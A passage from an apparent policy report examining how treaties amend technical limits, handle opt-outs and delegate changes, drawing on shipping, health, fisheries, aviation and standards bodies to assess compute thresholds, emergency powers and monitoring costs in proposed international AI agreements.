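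The committee never voted on that proposal, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). Adopting the framework would have required two-thirds of the voting parties, but postponing it required only a simple majority. The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial amendments, including the limits for the North-East Atlantic, which the committee adopted separately in spring 2026.

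Governments made little progress on the framework itself in 2026. Nearly 100 delegations spoke about it at the committee's spring meeting, according to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026), and they agreed to hold two more rounds of talks. The second round ended on 27 November without an agreed text. Some delegations argued that the annex could not contain any compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). IMO had reserved 4 December for resuming the adjourned session and voting, but it used the day for further negotiation.

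The talks ended that day without a deal, but the committee approved a compromise outline as a basis for more talks in April 2027. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline would replace the framework's two sets of targets with a single set that splits in two at an unspecified date. It would also let companies invest in clean shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga complained that the outline simply delayed "the major fights" until the next session.

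Even a complete agreement in April would not take effect quickly. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said that governments must recirculate substantive changes for six months before adopting them, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). Adoption could then come in about October 2027, and the 16-month wait would end in early 2029. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* likewise puts the start of any carbon price in 2029 at the earliest.

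The same committee, using the same treaty and procedure, passed the North-East Atlantic limits without much trouble. Those limits extended a familiar kind of rule to another stretch of sea, whereas the framework would have created a new fund and pushed the whole industry towards much more expensive fuel. In October 2026, sustainable methanol delivered in Singapore cost $48.47 per gigajoule, compared with $22.78 for conventional fuel oil. Oil producers had an obvious reason to resist. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blames a handful of countries for the failure and notes that most countries still supported the core design. The 57 votes to adjourn suggest that many more had doubts at one point, though some of those governments may have been responding to American threats.

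### AI rules that could change this way

AI rules most resemble a schedule or a table of limits when the duty stays the same and only its reach changes. If a treaty required governments to report every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, members could lower that number by a procedure like the ozone adjustment. They could also update a list of the dangerous abilities that developers must test for, the types of chip that governments must track, or the kinds of incident that governments must report. The treaty would have to name each list and number that members may change, and probably limit how far they can change it.

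A new kind of duty would need ratification. Members could not use an adjustment to turn a duty to report training runs into a duty to stop them, or to create a fund for sharing AI's benefits. Extending a treaty on training compute to the computing power used to run models would also need ratification, as adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol does. Drafters could avoid that problem by covering both uses from the beginning, even if they set no limit on computing power for running models until later.

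Some changes that look technical would have large economic effects. Lowering a reporting threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would give more developers some paperwork, but lowering a cap by the same amount could end projects worth billions of dollars. Governments would probably treat the lower cap as a new bargain, as they did the Net-Zero Framework, whatever procedure the treaty allowed. The CFC adjustments are a partial counterexample, since they turned a required 50% cut into a complete ban. But by then governments broadly agreed on the aim and manufacturers had substitutes to sell, whereas frontier AI developers have no obvious substitute for computing power.

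In shipping, countries whose fleets make up half of the world's tonnage can block an amendment by objecting to it. If an AI treaty copied this rule but counted computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could block any change alone. A rule that ignored computing power would let many small countries tighten limits on American companies, and the United States might then refuse to join.

Negotiators should also avoid lists of individual models, which would fall behind much as the drug lists have. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a better design. An AI treaty could permanently forbid certain outcomes, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and keep a separate list of broad model types that inspectors must examine. If the list fell behind, inspectors might miss a dangerous new model, but using it to cause a forbidden outcome would still be illegal.

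## Opt-outs, objections and filed differences

Most treaties that let a majority change a rule, including the shipping conventions, also let a single government opt out of the change. The ozone adjustments are an exception.

A government that joins a treaty cannot know what later majorities will decide, and its parliament approved only the original text. An opt-out limits this risk by letting a government escape a rule adopted by others if it objects before a deadline. It also makes proposals easier to pass, since a government has less reason to block a rule it will not have to obey. Without opt-outs, reluctant governments would probably insist on consensus or give the treaty's members much less power to change the rules.

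Governments can escape single rules in four main ways.

| Form | Example | Deadline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an amendment | International Health Regulations | 10 months after notice | The old version still applies |
| Objecting to a ban or quota | Whaling and fisheries | 90 days for whaling, 60 for Northwest Atlantic fisheries | The ban or quota does not apply |
| Entering a reservation to a listing | Endangered species | 90 days after the meeting | The state counts as a non-member for trade in that species |
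| Filing a difference | Aviation | Immediately, or within 60 days for an amended standard | The state keeps its own practice and others know about it |

### Rejecting new health rules

Members of the World Health Organization can adopt regulations that bind all of them except those that reject the regulations or enter reservations in time. They used this power on 1 June 2024 to amend the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The amendments created a new highest alert level, called a pandemic emergency, and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. Members adopted the amendments by consensus, according to a European Union decision.

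WHO formally notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024. They had until 19 July 2025 to object, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, less than 16 months after adoption. South Centre (2025), a think tank for developing countries, contrasts this process with the Pandemic Agreement, which governments must ratify.

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, in a statement from its health department (HHS), *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy* (2025). President Trump had already announced that the country would leave WHO, but the amendments would still have bound it if it had said nothing. Kennedy claimed the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. Experts quoted in FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations*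 (2025) called this "entirely untrue". The rejection was still valid, because a government does not need a good reason to reject an amendment.

The American reversal shows the risk of long objection periods. Under President Biden, the United States proposed some of the first changes in January 2022 and joined the consensus in 2024, but its government changed during the ten months allowed for objections.

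Italy also rejected the amendments (9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*), and South Centre mentions a few other countries. Britain spent the ten months reviewing the changes and then let them take effect, according to a UK Parliament statement. Germany's constitution requires legislation before such amendments can bind it, so it could not accept them by staying silent (German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*). A rule that takes effect by default may therefore save little time in countries where parliament has to act.

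Earlier opt-outs had complicated the timetable. In 2022 WHO's members shortened the period for objecting to future amendments from 18 months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change, so they had until March 2026 to decide on the 2024 amendments. Each round of opt-outs can leave members bound by different rules, including those on how the rules are amended.

### Whales and turbot

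The International Whaling Commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority. A change normally takes effect 90 days after members receive notice. If one government objects, the others get extra time to object too, so they can see which rivals have refused a limit before deciding whether to accept it.

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had voted against the moratorium but did not object, although Iceland's parliament decided against objecting by a single vote.

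Norway stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season, then resumed it in 1993 under its old objection. It has set its own quotas ever since, and its boats usually catch several hundred minke whales a year. The convention allows this. The United States formally found in 1993 that Norway was undermining the commission's work, but imposed no trade sanctions.

Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium on commercial whaling after the United States threatened to cut its access to American fishing grounds. It lost that access within a few years anyway, as American boats took over the fishing. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. An opt-out can keep a dissatisfied government in a treaty, where it still shares data and attends meetings, but a member that has given up its opt-out may eventually leave.

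The moratorium survived Norway's objection because few countries still wanted to hunt whales. Objections do more damage when several countries want the same fish. In early 1995 the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization divided that year's turbot catch of 27,000 tonnes among its members. Canada received 16,300 tonnes and the European Union received 3,400, although Spanish and Portuguese boats had recently caught most of the turbot. Members approved the split by 6 votes to 5, with two abstentions.

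The EU objected on 3 March and gave itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. If everyone else had caught their full share, the total would have reached about 42,000 tonnes, more than 50% above the agreed limit. The objection was legal, but Canada would not respect it. On 9 March Canadian officers fired warning shots at the *Estai*, a Spanish trawler in international waters, and seized it. In April the two sides agreed to roughly equal shares for that year, with an observer on every boat. By objecting, the EU ended up with about three times its original quota.

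Spain sued Canada at the International Court of Justice, but Canada had used an opt-out of its own. In May 1994 it had accepted the court's jurisdiction except in disputes about its enforcement against fishing boats in that area. In 1998 the court ruled that it could not hear the case.

### Reservations that others can make worthless

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) lists species whose trade its members must ban or control. A two-thirds majority can change the lists, and the change takes effect 90 days after the meeting. A member that enters a reservation on a species within those 90 days counts as a non-member for trade in that species.

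A country's reservation to a treaty rule does not release its trading partners from that rule. In 1989 the members of CITES, the wildlife trade treaty, voted to ban international commercial trade in African elephant ivory. Several southern African countries, including Botswana, South Africa and Zimbabwe, entered reservations because they had large herds and wanted to sell ivory. But Japan, a major buyer, and most other importers accepted the ban, so the reservations were of little use. Legal exports from southern Africa resumed only in 1999, after CITES members approved a limited sale to Japan.

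Reservations are more useful to countries that can trade with one another. Iceland, Japan and Norway all have reservations on some whale species and have traded whale meat among themselves. They needed only a few willing partners to get around the trade ban.

### Differences that governments fail to report

The 1944 Chicago Convention gives states a much looser exit from aviation standards. Under Article 90, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of member states disapprove. Under Article 38, a state that finds it "impracticable" to comply, or thinks it necessary to keep a different rule, must tell ICAO how its practice differs. According to a document published by the Austrian Parliament, states must report their disapproval, their differences or their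 compliance before a measure becomes binding.

Suppose a new standard requires one kind of runway light and a country's airports use another. If the country files the difference, foreign pilots can learn what to expect. The country does not have to change its lights, and nobody votes on whether its reasons are good enough.

The system works badly when a government neither complies nor reports a difference. Audits found that more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying and reporting differences, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec's description of an ICAO manual. A 2013 council paper, ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, called reporting "far from satisfactory". It listed causes including unclear standards, poor translations, a lack of trained staff and frequent amendments. In some cases, ICAO took between 8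 and 45 months after an amendment applied to publish the differences that states had reported. ICAO has since moved reporting online, but governments still have to compare their own rules with the standards before they can report differences.

The complaint about frequent amendments matters for the pacing objection because it means that an international body can change its rules faster than its members can put them into practice. The paper's draft resolution allowed no more than one amendment a year to each set of standards, and called for "broad, mature and stable" standards with the technical details in separate documents. Countries that employ only a few AI specialists might have the same trouble keeping up with an AI body that revised its tests every month.

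Compliance is incomplete as well. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67 per cent for audits from 2022 to 2024. The score measures how much of an effective safety system a state has, including aviation laws, qualified inspectors and procedures for licensing airlines, not what share of the standards airlines obey. States scored lowest on investigating accidents (56.05 per cent) and only slightly higher on resolving known safety problems (57.14 per cent).

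Other governments can protect themselves from some of these failures. ICAO (2022) reminded its members by letter that they must check foreign airlines flying in their territory and act when safety requires it. If a country's standards are weak, others may refuse to recognise its pilots' licences or let its airlines land. The country therefore has a reason to comply even if its neighbours do not.

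### Whether the default matters

Many governments that could opt out never do. *Treaty Options* (Galbraith, 2013) argues that the way a treaty frames a choice affects what states choose, even when the legal options are the same. For example, it compares two kinds of clauses that let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about a treaty. Some apply only to states that opt in, while others apply to every state that does not opt out.

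Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations* reports that 80 per cent of states stayed under the court's jurisdiction where they had to opt out, but only a small percentage accepted it where they had to opt in. The UN climate convention uses an opt-in clause, and the Netherlands was the only country to have accepted the court's jurisdiction under it. Galbraith explains the difference using a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to stay with the default. The European Society of International Law's *Behavioral International Law and Economics* describes the same bias in individuals.

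She also found that states joined separate optional protocols to human rights treaties much more often than they accepted opt-in clauses inside the main treaty. She recommended that negotiators avoid opt-in clauses and use opt-out clauses or ordinary reservations, with optional protocols as a last resort.

The gap may have other explanations. Negotiators may choose opt-out clauses for treaties whose members already trust the court, although Hyvarinen reports that the pattern remained after Galbraith considered other factors. Opting out also attracts attention, so a government might stay in to avoid looking unreliable rather than because of a bias. Either way, the default increases the number of states that accept the rule. These percentages do not show whether the default also persuades more states to join the treaty.

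The default probably has the most influence on governments that do not care much. Few states expect to be sued over an ordinary treaty, so accepting the court's jurisdiction seems low-risk. But Norway had a lot to lose from the whaling ban, as did the EU from the turbot quota, and both objected in time. For an AI treaty, a default of being bound might bring in a hundred countries that have no leading laboratory but have no effect on the two countries that matter most.

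Powerful governments may also fight over whether silence should count as consent. In 2010, members of the International Criminal Court gave it jurisdiction over the crime of aggression. An article on Völkerrechtsblog explains that some delegates thought the court should need the aggressor state's consent and others disagreed, so they compromised on an opt-out clause that treated silence as consent. The article warns that also requiring each state to ratify the change would give governments two ways to protect their leaders. In December 2017, after pressure from Britain, France and others, the members decided that the court could not try nationals of a member state for aggression unless that state had ratified the change.

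### A lower compute limit and two rivals

Suppose an AI treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its members vote to lower the limit to 10²⁵ because training has become more efficient, and each government has ten months to opt out. Two countries, A and B, have all the leading laboratories, and A opts out on the last day.

A's developers may still use 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as B's. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, as in the earlier examples, B's obedience to the safety rule gives its rival a lead of about 3.3 years, because 2^3.3 is roughly 10. The world is not much safer either, since A can still build the models that the lower limit was meant to prevent.

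B would probably expect this and opt out too. The table gives each country's satisfaction with each result on an invented scale, where 4 is best.

| | B accepts the lower limit | B opts out |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts the lower limit** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A opts out** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B accepts, A scores 4 by opting out and 3 by accepting. If B opts out, A scores 1 by opting out and 0 by accepting. A therefore does better by opting out whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both opt out and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had accepted the limit.

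Aviation is different because a country that files a difference on runway lights gains no advantage over the others. Other countries still benefit from keeping the standard lights, and their pilots only need to know about the exception. A compute limit works more like the turbot quota, where one side's restraint leaves more for the other. The limit is also harder to protect than the ivory ban, because a developer does not need foreign customers to train a dangerous model.

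An opt-out by a country without large data centres would matter much less, at least at first. But if developers could move their training runs there, a small country could profit from opting out, much as some countries profit from low taxes.

### Opt-outs that do less damage

One remedy is to make governments give reasons for their objections and let someone else examine them. Amendments to the Northwest Atlantic fisheries treaty, adopted twelve years after the turbot dispute and in force since 2017, require this. An objecting government must explain its objection and say what it will do instead to conserve the fish.

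The newer fisheries treaty for the South Pacific is stricter. A government may object only on the grounds that a decision unfairly discriminates against it or conflicts with the treaty or other international law, and it must adopt alternative measures with an equivalent effect. A panel then reviews the objection. In 2013 Russia objected to a decision that gave it no share of the jack mackerel catch. Within three months, a panel found that the decision was discriminatory but that Russia's alternative was not equivalent. It recommended letting Russia fish once it was clear that the other countries would not catch the full amount allowed.

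A similar panel for AI could reject reasons like Kennedy's, which a duty to give reasons would not rule out by itself. It might also accept some alternatives to a compute limit, such as strict testing of every model. But the panel would need to know whether those tests were as protective as the limit, and experts might well disagree. Three months is also a long time for a dangerous training run to continue while the panel decides.

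Another remedy could be to apply the lower limit only while both A and B accept it. If either opts out, both go back to 10²⁶. This would remove the results worth 4 and 0 from the table, because one country could no longer be free of the lower limit while the other was bound by it. Each country would score 3 if both accepted and 1 if either refused, so neither would gain by opting out.

If one country's opt-out is meant to release the others from a rule, negotiators would have to write that into the treaty. General treaty law lets states suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach, but a lawful opt-out is not a breach. Reservations normally work in both directions, so if A exempts itself from a duty towards B, B does not owe A that duty either. This is useful for duties such as extradition, which countries owe to each other separately, but not for a limit on the size of AI models, because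 a laboratory in B cannot exceed the limit for A alone while keeping to it for everyone else.

In the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not agreed to it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new ships and kept them to avoid a delay. An AI developer that had cancelled a project or sold its chips might also face a delay if a limit were lifted, so a treaty should settle who is opting out before anyone has to comply. The extra time for objections in the whaling convention serves this purpose.

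Release makes the rule fairer, but it does not make 10²⁶ FLOP a safe limit again. It also fails to deter A from opting out if A prefers an open race to shared restraint, because opting out gives A that race.

Barring opt-outs is the only one of these remedies that would keep the lower limit in force for both countries. Drafters could bar them for a few core rules, such as the training limit and access for inspectors, and let governments file differences on less important ones, such as the format of test reports. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments will sometimes accept rules they cannot opt out of. But A and B might join only if changes to the limit needed both of their votes. Either country could then block a lower limit and keep it at 10²⁶ for both, but could not exempt only itself from a stricter one. If they refused even that, their only way out would be to leave the treaty.

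## Letting a technical body move the limits in an AI treaty

Some AI proposals would let an official change a limit first and ask governments afterwards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI give a detailed example in their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

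The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². The ban is strict by today's standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin for better training methods, but they call their numbers guesses.

An Executive Council governs the coalition. At first its only members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. A technical body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years. Normally the technical body proposes changes to the limits, and either government can veto them. But where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the number of chips an owner may keep outside monitored sites, and the boundaries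 of banned research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

One reason to let a technical body move the limits is that AI progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of ordinary progress.

### Thirty days under the draft

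Suppose the technical body tests a monitored model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP and finds a dangerous ability that it had expected only in models trained with more than 10²⁴.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Director-General lowers the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. A developer partway through a run of 5 × 10²³ must stop. |
| 1–29 | The American and Chinese governments study the test results and decide whether to approve the change. |
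| 30 | If both have approved, the ban stays at 10²³. If either has refused or has not answered, it returns to 10²⁴. |

The emergency power removes nearly all of the delay between choosing a number and applying it. In the compute cap example, a three-year wait left the cap eight times too high, whereas a cap set under the emergency power would start at the right level. But the new cap would last only a month unless both governments agreed to keep it, and a month is little time for experts from two rival countries to settle what a test means. It might not last even that long, because each government also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions.

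A refusal would do less damage than the table suggests, because a separate clause requires both American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve every run above 10²² FLOP in writing. If China refused the lower ban, American inspectors could still withhold approval from any Chinese run above 10²³ FLOP, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American runs. The technical body can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

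The emergency power matters most below 10²² FLOP, where training runs need no approval. If it became possible to train dangerous models below that level, the technical body would have to lower the monitoring threshold to detect them, and a single government could reverse the change after a month.

### Reversing the default

The treaty could instead let the change stand unless the Council rejects it. Who gains power then depends on how many votes a rejection takes.

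| Rule after 30 days | One government approves, the other does not answer | One approves, the other refuses | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless both approve (the draft) | Old limit | Old limit | Old limit |
| Stands unless either rejects | Lower limit | Old limit | Old limit |
| Stands unless both reject | Lower limit | Lower limit | Old limit |

If either government can reject the change, having it take effect by default makes a difference only when one of them stays silent. This would help if a government were distracted or divided. A determined opponent could still block the change, though it would have to do so openly.

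Requiring both governments to reject the change to block it would shift much more power, because the Director-General and one government could then bind the other indefinitely. American companies might face a limit that only China and the Director-General supported, or the reverse. Neither government would be likely to join on those terms. If both did, they would fight hard over who became Director-General.

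MIRI's other draft treaty puts a 15-member council in charge, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. An emergency change still needs approval to last beyond 30 days. But if the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority of those voting decides, so a limit could stay in force even if the United States and China both voted against it. Amending the main text is much harder, because any member state can stop an amendment by rejecting it within 90 days, even if the council recommended it.

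Scher and colleagues would give the two leading powers, the United States and China, far more control. Together they could amend the entire agreement for everyone, while other members could only make recommendations. The small Council is meant to keep the agreement flexible, since fewer governments have to agree, but every other member would have to accept a treaty that two countries can rewrite.

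A veto usually preserves the bargain that governments originally made, but a veto over changes to a compute limit preserves only the number. Better training methods let developers do more within the same limit, so a government that wants looser rules can get them by blocking any change. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods to slow this loosening, but they accept that some progress may continue. If the limit instead fell every year unless both governments agreed to stop it, a veto would no longer loosen the rules.

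### The European Commission's unused power

The EU already has a compute threshold that officials can change without a new law. European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the relevant part of the AI Act. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it has "high impact capabilities", which brings the extra duties on testing and security. The Commission can amend the number through a delegated act, a measure that legislators have authorised it to adopt itself. Article 97 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out the procedure:

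1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the new threshold.
2. It notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote.
3. Either institution has three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

A change therefore takes effect unless a majority of Parliament's members or a qualified majority of governments objects, so no single government can block it. This gives the Commission more lasting power than the Director-General in Scher and colleagues' draft, but the Commission cannot act immediately. Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke that power.

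Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but that it had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still had the same number in September 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force. A three-month objection period cannot explain that delay. Bertuzzi points to a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable for companies.

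It is also unclear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But a regulator worried about a particular ability should lower it, because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed to produce that ability. Governments need to decide what a threshold is for before a technical body can adjust it sensibly.

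Under the Act, the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has capabilities equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An outdated threshold does less harm if officials can also judge individual models. In a treaty, however, an international body would have to single out one country's model, which that country might resist more strongly than a general limit.

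### Raising the limit and leaving the treaty

A technical body also needs to know when it may relax a limit that has become too strict. In a July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None of them set out conditions for ending the agreement once it had succeeded. Their exit clauses mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

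Finke compares several conditions for raising a compute cap. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger may be no smaller when the date arrives, and developers who expected the cap to end could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to verify, but it would be weak evidence about larger models that nobody had yet trained.

He thinks that progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would track the danger best, but nobody knows how to decide when there has been enough progress. For example, governments could require that some capable model withstand a fixed amount of effort to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that passed such a test. No tester defeated it on all ten tasks in a combined 3,000 hours, but several people did within five days of its developers opening it to the public.

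He therefore recommends restricting training first and choosing the conditions later. The restrictions would last five years, while a new organisation worked out proposals for relaxing them. The parties would then have to agree on the conditions. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This timetable favours whichever government likes the limits least, because that government could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension, and be free of the cap after five years. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of the parties could be enough to move to the next phase. But that subset would probably have to include the United States and China, so either could still refuse to agree.

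Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this number on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to train larger models by the time the outside country's data centre was ready. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

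Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. The estimate assumes that construction does not get faster and that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion. If they could predict it, they could start the process earlier and the treaty could require longer notice.

Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice because they worry more about the country that leaves. That country would have to spend the year giving up or disabling its large groups of AI chips under supervision. This would reassure the remaining members, but a country that left to build more powerful AI would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

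### How growing compute could undermine a pause

An agreement may also stop working even if every member obeys it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If one secretly resumes development, the other must find out and restart its own work before it loses its position.

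If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. If it first complied with the pause for a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it would have more computing power when it resumed. The gap between the two countries' models would be the same, but the leader would have less time to respond.

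Gan then tests whether monitoring could keep both countries in the agreement. He assigns these invented payoffs to each country, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It secretly advances and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race. Let *p* be the chance of this happening. Cheating then yields 1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) on average, while honest pausing yields 2.5. Cheating is therefore the worse choice when *p* is above about 32 per cent.

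Suppose monitoring exposes a secret advance an average of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond. The chance of exposure in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is about 0.383. If *w* shrinks, *m* must rise to keep that chance the same.

But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month, which is enough only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9 of the pause, after which sufficient monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from pausing.

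The date changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
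| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, but cooperation does not break down then. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and a follower that cheated from month 31.8 on could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and he acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he places on survival and strategic control. Other inputs, such as the follower's initial 12-month catch-up time, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan replaces his own risk figures with the scenario's much more extreme ones, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The paper also has only one author and has not been peer reviewed.

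He also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the leader's paused models. But in his own simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

The standard of deterrence is low as well. With a 32 per cent chance of exposure, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance of success to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. Each country would lose about 5.2 from this, far more than the 1.5 it gains, so the pause in the example could never begin under this stricter standard.

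Gan's general point is more convincing than his dates. If computing power keeps growing during a pause and nothing else changes, each country has less and less time to respond to a secret advance. An agreement can therefore stop working even though its text stays the same. By month 24 of the example, both countries may have kept every promise, but neither is still willing to pay for the monitoring that deters the other from cheating. Freezing the number of chips would stop the decline in the model, but Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips without ending their production.

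Lowering a training limit would not solve this problem, because Gan's two countries have already stopped improving their models. They need cheaper monitoring or a faster response. Scher and colleagues' draft allows 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. The Director-General's emergency power does not extend to raising that number, which requires the agreement of both the United States and China. The first full review comes three years after the agreement enters into force, 17 months after cooperation would have become too expensive in Gan's example. The Council could act sooner, but Gan suggests that governments could agree from the start on a detection standard that tightens over time, or plan to end the pause earlier.

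## The speed of international technical standards

An AI treaty could also leave details to organisations that already write technical standards, which are published specifications for a product, a test or a way of working. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, so their standards need no ratification, but writing one can still take years.

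### From proposal to publication

A standard can pass through six stages. Most of the times in this table come from *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course by Standard Norge, the Norwegian standards body.

| Stage | What happens | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | Experts write a first text | None fixed |
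| Committee draft | The committee's national bodies comment | 8 weeks, or up to 16 |
| Enquiry | All national bodies comment and vote | 8 weeks for translation, then 12 |
| Approval | National bodies hold a final vote | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Staff prepare the final text | None fixed |

According to ISO, a proposal needs a simple majority, and at least five members must offer experts to work on it. In later votes, two-thirds of the committee's participating members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Committees can skip the two drafting stages and the final vote.

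ISO committees can develop a standard on an 18-, 24- or 36-month track. These periods begin when members approve the project, so they exclude the vote on the proposal and any time spent winning support for it. On the 36-month track, the draft reaches the enquiry stage after about 24 months, and on the 24-month track after about 12. Both leave about a year for translation, voting, corrections and publication, so the faster track saves time only on drafting. The shortest route, straight from an approved proposal to enquiry, can take as little as nine months.

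The joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology also has a fast track, which lets an outside organisation submit a finished standard directly to the enquiry vote. Ecma, an industry standards body, used it in December 2006 for Office Open XML, Microsoft's document format. In September 2007 only 17 of the 32 participating members that voted approved the draft, and 26 per cent of all votes were negative, so it failed both tests. It passed the following spring after changes, but four countries appealed, and ISO and IEC did not publish it until November 2008. The fast track saved drafting time, but settling the disagreement still took almost two years.

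In the invented compute cap example, if drafters set the cap just before a one-year enquiry and publication period, it would start out twice as high as it should be. That is much better than eight times as high under the single treaty, but standards bodies would be an odd place to make such a political choice.

### When a voluntary standard has legal effect

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or treaty requires their use. For example, the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. An ISO/IEC standard can therefore influence national AI laws without an AI treaty.

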